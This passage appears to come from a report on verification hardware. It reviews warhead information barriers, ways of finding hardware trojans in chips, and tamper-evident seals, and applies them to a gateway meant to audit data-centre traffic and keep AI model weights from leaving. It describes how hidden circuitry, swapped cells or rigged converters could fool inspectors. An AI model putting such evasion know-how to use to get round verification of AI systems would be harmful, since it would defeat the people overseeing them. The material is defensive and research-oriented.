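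TRIS reduces a spectrum to sixteen energy groups. It ignores two of them and sets a separate tolerance for each of the rest. The group around uranium-235's main gamma ray must match the template within 1%. The group around americium-241 may differ by 20%, because the amount of americium in plutonium varies. The host and inspector each enter a random number, and the device uses both numbers to generate the key that signs the template. The inspector can check the signature at later visits.

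Sandia intended the host to supply all this equipment. Inspectors had brought their own under earlier missile treaties, but these devices would measure the weapons themselves. The TRIS manual, quoted in *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017), ranks protecting classified information above the inspector's confidence and concludes that the host must provide the equipment. This puts the inspector in the weakest starting position by the usual test of who last had sole control of the equipment.

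VNIITF evaluated Sandia's processor and then designed its own. Sandia had chosen PC/104 boards, a compact type of industrial computer, because it thought their simplicity helped inspection. Kryukov and colleagues rejected them because they had several layers, carried chips that covered their own solder joints, and needed an operating system. VNIITF wanted two-layer boards and its own software in assembly language, so that a given source text could produce only one program.

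The Russian designers were also more pessimistic about chips. Even complete documents do not prove what is in the silicon, so Kryukov and colleagues assumed that any component might contain a "shadow processor" that could monitor the calculation and change its result. They could not rule this out, so they tried to make sure that nothing could switch it on. The housing blocks outside signals, and detectors inside it are triggered by attempts to send one. If a detector goes off, the device's processor erases its data and cuts the power to the measuring equipment. The designers decided against masking signals with radio noise because neither party would trust a device that contained a transmitter.

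This is a sensible response to a problem that inspection alone cannot solve, but it leaves at least two ways to trigger hidden behavior. The radiation detector has to receive radiation from the host's object, so the host could hide a source nearby with an unusual energy pattern that acts as the trigger. A shadow processor could also detect which mode the machine is in. In VNIITF's "open" mode, for tests on known sources, a link to an ordinary computer is active and the automatic reset is off. In "closed" mode, for real items, the link is inactive and the reset is on. Geelhood and colleagues had warned against this kind of difference.

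### An information barrier on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser addressed the risk of a shadow processor by using a chip made before anyone had a reason to add one. They built IBX II around an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor. Both dated from the early 1980s, though the processor was designed in the 1970s.

They gave two reasons why such hardware should be easier to trust. First, it is thousands or even millions of times less capable than modern electronics, which makes it very hard to hide a useful backdoor in the software. Second, it is implausible that a manufacturer more than forty years ago planted a flaw that would defeat an information barrier nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed ever since.

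The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 serve only as resistors. Processors of the early 1990s had millions, and today's have billions. The original design files are not available, but hobbyists have reverse-engineered the chip. The Visual 6502 project photographed it at high resolution and derived a complete circuit diagram. The Monster 6502 project used that diagram to build a working copy out of individual transistors, and others have reproduced the chip on FPGAs. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other microprocessor is better understood at the transistor level.

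Two purpose-built cards connect the Apple to a standard sodium iodide detector. One supplies the detector's high voltage. The other amplifies each pulse and holds its peak while a converter measures it. A gamma ray of 3 million electronvolts (MeV) gives an amplified pulse of about 10 volts. The converter produces 12 bits, but the Apple's 6502 processor reads only the top eight, which gives 256 channels.

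The whole process takes about 50 microseconds, during which the device cannot record other gamma rays. At 2,000 counts per second, a typical rate for an inspection at one metre, the chance of another gamma ray arriving in that interval is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A measurement ends after 262,144 (2 to the power of 18) counts, which takes two to three minutes.

The detector's response can drift, so the designers wrapped welding rods containing thorium around the crystal. Thorium's decay chain produces a strong peak at 2.614 MeV. The program finds the peak, rescales the spectrum so that it falls in channel 226, and merges the channels into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T:

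χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over i = 1 to 12

Suppose there were only three bins, with a template of 1,000, 400 and 100 counts. A genuine item might give 1,020, 385 and 95. Its χ² is 400/1,000 + 225/400 + 25/100, or about 1.2. An item with extra radiation in the middle bin might give 940, 470 and 90, for a χ² of 3.6 + 12.25 + 1, or about 16.9. A genuine item would produce a value that high only about twice in 10,000 measurements, so a threshold of 14 would pass the first item and fail the second.

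The program occupies about 4,000 bytes, a hundred-thousandth of the NG-AMS disc image, and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

Kütt and Glaser reported 450 test measurements in three sets of 150. The first set used sodium-22 and caesium-137, and the averaged spectrum was essentially as good as one from a modern commercial detector. The second used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item. The third added a weak caesium-137 source to the cobalt to represent a fake. The genuine and fake items had clearly distinct χ² values, which fell on either side of an arbitrary threshold of 100.

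The tests show that a 1 MHz processor can perform the inspection. They are weaker evidence about real weapons because they involved one kind of fake and no plutonium. The paper also does not specify whether the 150 genuine runs were the ones averaged to make the template. If they were, the genuine items had a slight advantage, though each run would have contributed less than 1% of the average. The 450 runs also did not test whether the device was trustworthy, because nobody was trying to rig it. According to the Princeton account, Glaser challenged other researchers to build a simpler device or defeat this one.

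### How far age and simplicity can be trusted

The argument from age applies to a chip only if the chip is actually old. Factories still produce the 6502, and its current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. A state could put new silicon in an old package, and the published reconstructions would help it make a chip that behaved exactly like a 6502 until something triggered extra circuitry. Modern chip densities would leave room for an enormous amount of that circuitry.

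Kütt and Glaser knew this and planned to look for ways to compare chips with the known layout by X-ray microscopy, or to confirm their age and origin. The first method would depend little on the chip's age. It would rely on the chip's 8-micrometre technology being coarse enough to examine and on a trusted drawing for comparison.

Glaser's remark to Princeton Engineering that a backdoor in such a simple chip "basically would be impossible" is also too strong. A weak processor limits what a hidden function can do, but a function that turns "fail" into "pass" could fit in a dozen bytes. The better argument for simplicity is that 4,000 bytes amount to roughly 2,000 instructions, few enough for a team of inspectors to read in full.

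The processor is also only one part of the machine. The high-voltage card uses a modern commercial module, and the signal card has a 12-bit converter that every measurement passes through. A rigged converter could send the 6502 false pulse measurements. The Apple's memory and support chips matter too, and the reconstructions of the 6502 do not cover them. Kütt and Glaser suggested replacing the high-voltage module with separate parts and building a simpler computer with only a vintage processor and some memory. That would leave fewer parts to check, but the converter would still be one of them.

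The 6502 also has little computing power. Kryukov and colleagues wanted at least 100 million floating-point operations per second to analyse the peaks in a gamma spectrum, but the 6502 runs at one million cycles per second and has no floating-point hardware. It is fast enough for IBX II because comparing twelve numbers with a template takes very little arithmetic.

A data centre's gateway cannot take such a shortcut because it must hash every packet, and even a processor a hundred times as fast as the 6502 would be too slow.

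### Templates on punched cards

TRIS had stored its secret template electronically and signed it as a whole, so the host could not show an inspector any part of it. For IBX II, Glaser and colleagues proposed storing the template on a punched card instead. The card holds 512 bits: 24 for each of the twelve energy bins, 208 that the host chooses arbitrarily, and 16 for a checksum to catch reading errors.

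The host first measures one of its own warheads in private and punches the card. The inspector then selects a reference warhead, perhaps from the front of a missile. The device reads the card and displays its hash, which commits the host to those numbers. It then measures the warhead, and if the warhead matches, both sides accept the card. At each later inspection, the device displays the hash again and the inspector checks that it has not changed. The arbitrary bits prevent an inspector with a good idea of the weapon's design from hashing millions of plausible templates until one matches.

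The host can also reveal part of the template by laying a mask over the card, with holes that let inspectors read only chosen bits. One mask in the proposal shows that bins 5 to 8 each contain fewer than 8,192 counts and bins 9 to 12 each contain fewer than 4,096. Another uncovers all of bin 11, where the thorium calibration peak dominates. Inspectors could check that the count was plausible, which would make it harder for the host to upset the calibration with a hidden source. If relations between the parties improved, they could cut a new mask with more holes and keep the same card.

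Glaser and colleagues ran a test using 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. Counting statistics alone should push a genuine item's χ² above 30 about once in a thousand measurements, and all 100 values were well below 30. This is good evidence of repeatability with real plutonium, but the series included no fake.

Anyone can inspect a card, and a simple electromechanical reader would be fairly easy to authenticate. The hash is a weaker point because the inspection device calculates and displays it, so a rigged device could show the agreed hash while using different numbers. Glaser and colleagues said they would prefer to recognise the card by its own physical features.

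### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

Sandia has recently returned to the red and black computers of TRIS and changed who supplies which parts. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) proposed one barrier for many kinds of sensor, so that the parties would not have to work out new inspection procedures for each. They chose an FPGA because a microprocessor has more unneeded functions that somebody might exploit.

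Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) then split the supply between the host and the inspector in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The host provides the hardware for the red side, which handles the secret measurement, and the inspector provides the firmware that runs on it. Each party brings its own black side to receive the result.

The division gives each party control over the part that worries it most. The host builds the red hardware, so it need not worry about a hidden transmitter, and the inspector writes the firmware, so it knows what calculation the firmware specifies. The inspector also reads the answer on its own equipment, which partly addresses the complaint about the green LED and the battery.

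The host still has to read the inspector's firmware closely, because the firmware could hide secret bits in the way it reports an innocent result. The inspector has to establish that the host's FPGA really runs the firmware and feeds it the real detector signal. Supplying the hardware and firmware separately therefore narrows the inspector's problem to one piece of hardware, but the inspector would still want to examine samples of it.

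The same arrangement could work for a data-centre gateway, with the operator supplying the board and the auditor supplying the hashing firmware. The auditor would still have the same doubt about the board.

### The record since 2019

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that nearly thirty years of work had produced no viable system. They set two conditions, which no device had ever met at the same time: the host must not object to measurements on classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which might require direct access to the equipment afterwards.

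As host countries, the US certified AMS/IB and Russia certified an information barrier called AVNG. Russia built AVNG after a joint design effort with the US and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. It ran a simple open-source operating system and, according to White, had many features to help an inspector authenticate it. But Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier.

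Field exercises have continued. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) lists LETTERPRESS in 2020 and a Data Authentication Demonstration in 2022, and notes that LETTERPRESS was more about verification than authentication.

Other researchers have tried to rely less on the electronics. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes growing interest in methods that use the physics of the measurement to protect the secret.

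The most radical recent device combines such a method with a circuit that has no processor. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that vintage computers only reduce the authentication problem, because inspectors must still authenticate programmable logic and stored software. Their barrier has about 500 separate centimetre-scale components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors. Many are common types that either side can buy anywhere.

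The device fires short bursts of neutrons through the item towards a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. After each burst a capacitor charges at a steady rate, and its voltage acts as a clock. Two comparators open a gate when the voltage reaches one agreed level and close it at another. While the gate is closed, a transistor sends the detector's signal to ground before anything can record it. Only 15 components handle the raw signal. A row of LEDs shows the neutron count in binary.

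This gives the inspector actual counts rather than a pass light, so the researchers put a uranium foil in the beam to disguise the counts. In a treaty inspection, the inspector would not know the foil's thickness. The same foil stays in place for the reference item and the item under inspection, so the two remain comparable.

The test measured the rate of neutrons arriving after 54 to 58 microseconds, which uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and divided it by the rate in a later window, where absorption is weaker. Highly enriched uranium, standing in for the genuine item, gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium gave 0.482. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty.

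That result comes from the two days when the neutron generator was stable. On another day its output varied by more than 15%, and the researchers excluded those measurements. They have not yet tested plutonium, or a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

They also acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component at the factory or in transit, and that they have not addressed how to authenticate the detector, the power supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator. A circuit of 500 visible parts makes the processing far easier to inspect, but the processing is only one part of the system.

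None of these devices has been tested under a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

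## Checking that a chip matches its published design

Inspectors who trace every connection on a circuit board still have to trust its chips. On the data-centre gateway, this matters most for the FPGA that does the hashing. A chip's label is poor evidence of what is inside the package. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) describes dissolving the casings of a set of microSD memory cards sold as the same product under the same brand, and finding that they were built in many different ways.

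An auditor needs to know that the chip matches its published design and that the design contains no backdoor. Inspecting the chip under a microscope helps only with the first. If the designer put a backdoor in the source code, the chip will still match the published design.

### From source code to silicon

A designer first describes the circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like a computer program. For the gateway, this text would specify what happens to a packet on each clock cycle. People can read it, so it is the best place to look for a deliberate backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design with ordinary test cases, outside experts who try to break it, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated specification. Such proofs take a lot of labour and are difficult for complex hardware, although Baker and colleagues thought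 AI could reduce the work. A circuit that only buffers and hashes packets is much easier to verify than a general-purpose processor.

A proof covers only what is in the specification. A specification might require a correct hash for every packet but not forbid the chip from sending out anything else. A design that leaked customers' data could then meet the specification.

Software converts the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Most of the gates are "standard cells", small ready-made circuits from the chip factory's library. Each does one job, such as inverting a signal or storing a bit. More software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. The result is the layout, a drawing of every shape in every layer of the chip.

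An inspector can check both conversions, from source text to netlist and from netlist to layout, by rerunning the same software and comparing the files. Baker and colleagues point out that the software may give a different result each time, and that the design work for one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The inspector can instead use one program to check that the netlist computes the same function as the source text, and another to check that the layout connects the same cells as the netlist. Chip designers already run such checks to catch their own mistakes, but an inspector would also need a reason to trust the checking programs.

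The factory then makes masks from the layout and uses them to build the chip. The inspector, who until this point has compared one file with another, now has to compare a file with an object whose features may be only tens of nanometres across.

With an FPGA, the published hashing design is loaded as a configuration onto a general-purpose chip, whose layout the manufacturer normally keeps secret. Inspectors could compare one FPGA with another, but they could check the chip against its layout only if the manufacturer agreed to supply it.

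### Taking a chip apart

The semiconductor industry already dismantles chips to find out why they failed or to settle disputes over intellectual property. A laboratory removes the package, then etches or polishes away one layer at a time, photographing each with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of overlapping pictures and converts them into shapes. The laboratory then traces the wires from layer to layer to work out what they connect, a step called circuit extraction. Inspectors can compare the resulting netlist with the designer's.

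*Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) describes such a process, from joining the images to dividing the recovered circuit into blocks and identifying one that does elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that ordinary design software is not made for the comparison. It is designed for layouts that contain transistors, but a layout recovered from pictures of the metal layers contains only wires. They extended commercial tools to compare the wiring alone.

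Inspectors who mainly want to check the standard cells need only a single layer of images. The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, underneath the wiring, so a laboratory can turn the chip over and remove the silicon from the back. The images then show every standard cell, but not how the wires above connect them.

### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this shortcut on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer technology with finer features, and today's leading AI chips are several generations beyond 28 nanometres.

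A red team planted ten differences between each chip and its design, at random positions, and a blue team had to find them. The red team could not alter chips that a factory had already made, so it altered the design files instead (Tupe, 2023, *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*). This should make little difference to the comparison, because either way the chip and its design differ in ten places unknown to the blue team.

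The blue team milled the back of each chip, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed cells. It then looked for two kinds of change. Four places on each chip had a working cell where the drawing showed filler, which only occupies unused space. Working cells contain vias, small metal plugs that connect them to the wiring and appear as bright dots, so the software searched the supposed filler for dots. The other six places had a different working cell from the one in the drawing. To find these, the software used one picture of each cell type as a template and compared it with every other cell that had the same label.

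The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the team found only half of the replacements. The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on that chip, but the total is small enough for people to check by eye. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the analysis took no more than five. A speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, and Tupe reports that the researchers recommended working in a clean room.

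These are good results, but the red team made the task easier than a real adversary would. It chose its changes at random instead of looking for the cells that are hardest to tell apart. The blue team also examined only one or two square millimetres of each chip, and it would have missed a change confined to the upper wiring. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors, so the experiment did not test whether the designer was honest.

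### Cells that look alike

The misses at 28 nanometres could have come from noise in the images or from cells that were too similar to tell apart. The images were noisier than those of the older chips, and a better microscope could reduce that noise. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same published images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they aligned 50 examples and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the random noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of the two cells' vias that have a counterpart in the same place in the other cell. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 of these match, the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

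The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre chip. More importantly, one pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and five at 28 scored exactly 1. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Many of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

Sharper images of the vias cannot distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Removing layers from the front and photographing the lowest metal would distinguish some pairs, but hardly any of the opposites. Some pairs may differ in doping, the impurities that give each part of the silicon its electrical properties. Ordinary electron microscope images do not show doping, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the special techniques that do to be costly and hard to apply evenly across a whole chip.

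They predict that the problem will get worse in newer generations. The evidence is thin, because they had only one cell library from each of four generations and the large jump came with the last.

Dorschel and colleagues also used via positions to repeat the search for replaced cells. For each cell, they checked whether another type fitted the image better than the labelled type. This method found all 24 replacements, including the three that the blue team had missed.

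| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
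| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method produced far fewer false alarms on the oldest and newest chips and slightly more at 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres it was nearly useless, because bright flaws in the pictures looked like vias. The older template method worked well on those pictures, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. This was a re-analysis of a published data set, which is weaker evidence than a fresh blind test. It also provides little evidence about the identical pairs. When the researchers treated every cell in those pairs as swapped for its double, their method missed very many of the swaps.

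Designers can avoid this problem by keeping such cells out of the design. For a small processor at 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine types of cell that made up the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and speed and power each worsened by less than 0.05%. An adversary at the factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the drawing. Somebody has to examine each cell library only once, which takes about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of human review.

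Parties who commission a chip for the gateway could write this exclusion into their agreed requirements. That option doesn't help a buyer of finished chips, who had no say in which cells the designer used.

The study also assumes an adversary who only swaps one library cell for another. This is realistic for a single dishonest employee or someone who intercepts the design files. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an adversary with unlimited control of manufacturing, and a government that directs its own chip factory might come close to that. Designers also can't rely on making a layout impossible to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

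### Looking through the back of the chip

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so an inspected chip can never go into service. Huang wanted a method that works on a chip already soldered to its board and is cheap enough for ordinary owners. The motive, according to the 2024 post *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, was that makers of security chips offer users no way to inspect them, so a user cannot tell a real one from a fake.

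Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Digital camera sensors respond weakly in this range, but manufacturers add a filter that blocks infrared light. Huang removed the filter and shone light of about 1,050 nanometres at the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layers and returns to the camera.

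The picture is about a hundred times fainter than one taken in visible light, because at 1,000 nanometres the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

Infrared inspection requires a package that leaves the back of the chip bare, as two common types do. In a wafer-level chip-scale package, often used in phones, the chip sits face down on the board with no plastic around it. In a flip-chip ball-grid package, the manufacturer has also thinned and polished the back to help with cooling, which makes the images clear. The nuclear designers of 2001 wanted to avoid ball-grid packages, but these packages are an advantage for infrared inspection. A gateway's designer would still have to make any metal lid or heat sink removable.

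Infrared light cannot resolve features much smaller than a micrometre. In Huang's closest pictures, each pixel covered about 1.1 micrometres, while a logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. Individual gates therefore blur into a texture whose brightness depends on the kind of gates and the density of the wiring. Blocks of memory are large enough to measure, and Huang expects to determine a block's size to within a few rows or columns, even on chips from generations below 10 nanometres. Anyone can count the largest units, such as memory blocks, signal converters and the circuits that drive the chip's external connections.

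An infrared picture could easily miss a small change among the gates, so Huang pairs it with a self-test, in which the chip exercises its own logic and reports a checksum. A rigged chip could pass the self-test by using extra circuitry to supply the expected checksum. But the more of the chip's internal state the checksum depends on, the more circuitry it takes to fake, until the extra circuitry is large enough to alter the infrared picture.

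Huang roughly estimated that on a 28-nanometre chip, adding a few bits of state would be enough to show up in an image. The estimate assumes that the extra gates are close together. If they were scattered over the chip, each might be indistinguishable from the surrounding texture. Huang suggests that measuring signal delays inside the chip could rule out scattered gates. The combination also works much better with an open design, because the inspector then knows what the image should show.

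### Counting the memory on a chip

The Baochip-1x is a 22-nanometre chip whose makers chose its package to allow infrared inspection and published at least part of its source code. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Huang, 2026) uses the chip to show how an inspector can look for hidden memory.

A few extra kilobytes of memory would not change the size of such a chip, and their effect on its power consumption would be too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation. The designer could also make the memory respond only after a secret sequence of inputs, so software could not realistically find it. However, even the smallest memory block is easy to see in an infrared picture. Huang counted the blocks on the Baochip-1x and found the same number as in the source code.

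The pictures also show how large each block is. One block should hold 1,024 words of 32 bits. Its picture shows a central spine with four dark rectangles of storage on each side. The circuits that read and write the columns run along the bottom edge, 16 on each side, which accounts for the 32 bits in each word. The storage cells are too small to see, but the source code implies that each rectangle has 64 rows and that each column circuit serves four cells per row. Each rectangle would then hold 64 × 4 × 16 = 4,096 bits, and all eight would hold 32,768 bits, which matches the expected 1,024 words.

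Adding columns to a memory block would require more of the visible circuits along its edge. Extra rows are harder to rule out. Someone using the factory's approved memory designs would have to enlarge the circuitry that selects the rows, and that change should be visible. Someone with the access needed to draw a custom memory might fit in one more row. Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably reveal the extra row at 22 nanometres but cannot rule out a clever enough attempt to hide it.

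Inspection reduces what an adversary can hide from several kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes. This would reassure an operator who fears that the gateway has room to collect customers' conversations, but it would be less reassuring to an auditor who fears a hidden switch. A sixteen-byte trigger or a copy of a secret key would still fit, though the adversary would also have to hide the circuitry that uses it. Huang considers the remaining risk too small, and too expensive to exploit, for most attackers to bother with. That is reasonable for someone protecting their own passwords, but a state trying to evade a treaty would have much more to gain.

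Fail Sec Labs took the sharpest pictures of the Baochip-1x with a costly laser microscope. Home-built equipment shows many of the same details less clearly. With a typical lens, each picture from Huang's own machine covers a patch only 0.8 millimetres wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres needs a few hundred overlapping pictures. Panorama software works poorly on a chip's repetitive patterns, so Huang wrote software that joins the pictures accurately enough for another program to estimate the number of gates.

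Infrared inspection is attractive for arms control mainly because it can cover every unit. An auditor could photograph the chips in a gateway after six months of use without removing it from the operator's building. Huang mentions that a related technique, which aims an intense laser at chosen points on a chip, may be able to read out the chip's data, so the operator would probably insist on switching the gateway off first.

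### Why the most advanced chips resist inspection

Nobody has a comparable check for the processors that train AI models. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image all of a leading-edge chip, which they say has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. The nearest approach is X-ray ptychography, which Huang says can establish the pattern of transistors on a chip without destroying it. The X-rays have to come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building, and only a handful of sites can do the work. Somebody could tamper with the chip on the way there or back. Puschner and colleagues, quoted in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, considered X-ray methods more promising than removing the chip's layers but still at an early stage.

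Destructive inspection of a large AI processor would be slow. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. A large AI processor covers around 800 square millimetres, so at the same speed one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph the layer that contains the cells. A leading-edge chip would take longer because its finer features require smaller pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. This estimate also covers only one layer, and a modern chip may have up to 100.

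Baker and colleagues think a determined verifier could go much faster by paying for more equipment. It could take many copies of the chip, strip each down to a different layer, and photograph them all at once. It could also cut each layer into pieces, or use a machine with many electron beams. Some machines that draw the masks for chip factories already have 260,000 beams.

But spreading the layers over many copies assumes that the copies are identical. If inspectors photograph the wiring of one chip and the transistors of another, the combined picture may not match either chip. A change made to only some of the copies could go undetected, depending on which layers the inspectors took from them.

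Inspectors could also save time by examining only the part that matters most, such as the module that holds the cryptographic keys. They would then have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses this module, which Baker and colleagues warn could be a decoy.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so even a perfect examination of one chip proves little about the next. How much this matters depends on how many rigged chips an operator would need to cheat. If hiding a large training run meant modifying thousands of processors, destructively examining a random sample would probably reveal some of them. If one rigged chip is enough, sampling offers much less protection. The gateway is close to this case, since a single rigged unit on a single link could let a model out of the building.

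Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Harack and colleagues expect companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and the governments behind them, to resist any joint inspection that could expose the secrets behind their lead. The experiments on older chips suggest that a designer might not have to disclose everything. The blue team worked mainly from the names and positions of the cells, and the published data set conceals which commercial cell libraries the chips used. But the photographs reveal a great deal to whoever takes them. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips, which may reduce the harm from disclosing it deliberately. This may not persuade a company that still has a lead to protect.

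### Giving up speed for inspection

Chips with larger features and fewer layers are easier to inspect. Hobbyists could photograph and reconstruct the whole 6502, and Harack and colleagues accept that reliable imaging is possible for simple chips with much larger features than today's. Each new manufacturing generation has made chips faster and more efficient, so a chip that inspectors can check after manufacture will usually perform worse than one they cannot. Harack and colleagues expect the performance loss to be greatest where recent progress has been fastest, in AI processors and the network hardware that connects them.

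An operator would not accept AI processors from a generation that inspectors can photograph in a few days, because the data centre would lose most of its value. The gateway is a better candidate because it does one simple job and can run at a modest clock speed. Its designers could use an older process, avoid cells that look alike and choose a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed. An auditor could then take a few units apart and photograph all the others in infrared. Taps next to the AI chips are more difficult because they would have to handle far more data and might need leading-edge chips themselves.

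Harack and colleagues conclude that anyone building verification on advanced chips must either get the parties to oversee the chips' manufacture together or design the system so that nobody has to trust a leading-edge chip.

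## Markings, seals and enclosures that reveal change

Even if inspectors compare a gateway's board with its drawings, photograph its chips and find nothing wrong, the operator's staff could alter it after they leave. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with their own equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, New START let the host partly dismantle the inspectors' equipment in an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present. Between uses, the equipment stayed in a facility that the host controlled.

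A known-state marking lets an inspector rely on the result of an earlier inspection. While the device is in a state that both sides accept, the inspector records one of its physical features, such as the pattern of scratches on a seal, and stores the record where the operator cannot alter it. On the next visit, the inspector measures the feature again and uses an agreed rule to decide whether it differs enough from the record to count as a mismatch.

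The inspector has to keep the first photograph itself, not just a hash of it. Two pictures of the same scratch never agree in every pixel, so their hashes would differ even if nobody had touched the device. A hash can still reveal later edits to the photograph, if both sides sign the hash on the day the photograph is taken and each keeps a copy.

### Identity, integrity and configuration

Identity means this is the same gateway the inspector examined last time. Integrity means nobody has opened it since. Configuration means its switches, cables and removable modules are in their agreed positions.

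A gateway can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the operator replaces it with a factory-fresh copy, the copy is unopened but is not the original gateway. If the operator moves the data centre's outgoing fibre from the gateway to an ordinary switch, the gateway is still the original and its case is intact, but the traffic no longer passes through it.

Geelhood and colleagues held that a valid seal must be unique and must show whether it has been broken. These two properties correspond to identity and integrity, while configuration usually needs separate marks.

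### Which patterns are hard to copy

A serial number is the simplest identity mark. An inspector can read it in seconds and use it to find the right record, but anyone who can print labels can copy it.

*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) sets out four principles that Don Bauder developed at Sandia. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, as counterfeiters had shown with the holograms on credit cards. Surface features can be copied at any magnification practical for field use. Any two-dimensional pattern can also be copied, however complicated it is. The hardest pattern to copy is one that formed at random in more than two dimensions.

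Some objects already have a random texture. IAEA Bulletin's *IAEA Safeguards* (2016) describes a laser scanner that maps the weld closing a container when the container enters service. Inspectors later rescan the weld and compare the maps. Nobody can move a weld intact to another container. A forger could still copy the weld's surface, according to Bauder's second principle, so the method depends on the copy costing more than the cheating is worth.

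If an item has no suitable texture, an inspector can add one. Sandia designed the reflective particle tag to identify individual missiles under arms-control treaties. The tag consists of crushed hematite, a shiny iron ore, in a clear adhesive that the inspector applies to the item and hardens with an ultraviolet lamp. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) gives a recipe for the original tag that is 72% hematite by weight. The particles in the new batch made for the paper averaged 0.18 millimetres across.

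When a light shines on the tag from one side, only the particle facets at the right angle reflect it into the camera, producing a picture that Tolk compares to a starry sky. When the light comes from another side, different particles reflect it. A forger would therefore have to put thousands of particles in the right places and tilt each one correctly. The adhesive must grip so tightly that the tag breaks into small pieces if somebody tries to peel it off.

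The tag reader has to return to within about a millimetre of its earlier position, because the reflections change quickly with angle. In *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe a reader that docks onto a frame around the tag and takes one picture under each of four lights.

Some hosts will not let inspectors touch the item, so the Sandia team was also developing a handheld reader that works without contact. The reader has to tolerate small tilts, so it would also tolerate small errors in a forgery. To compensate, the researchers planned to record the particles' shapes as well as their positions.

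### Comparing two pictures

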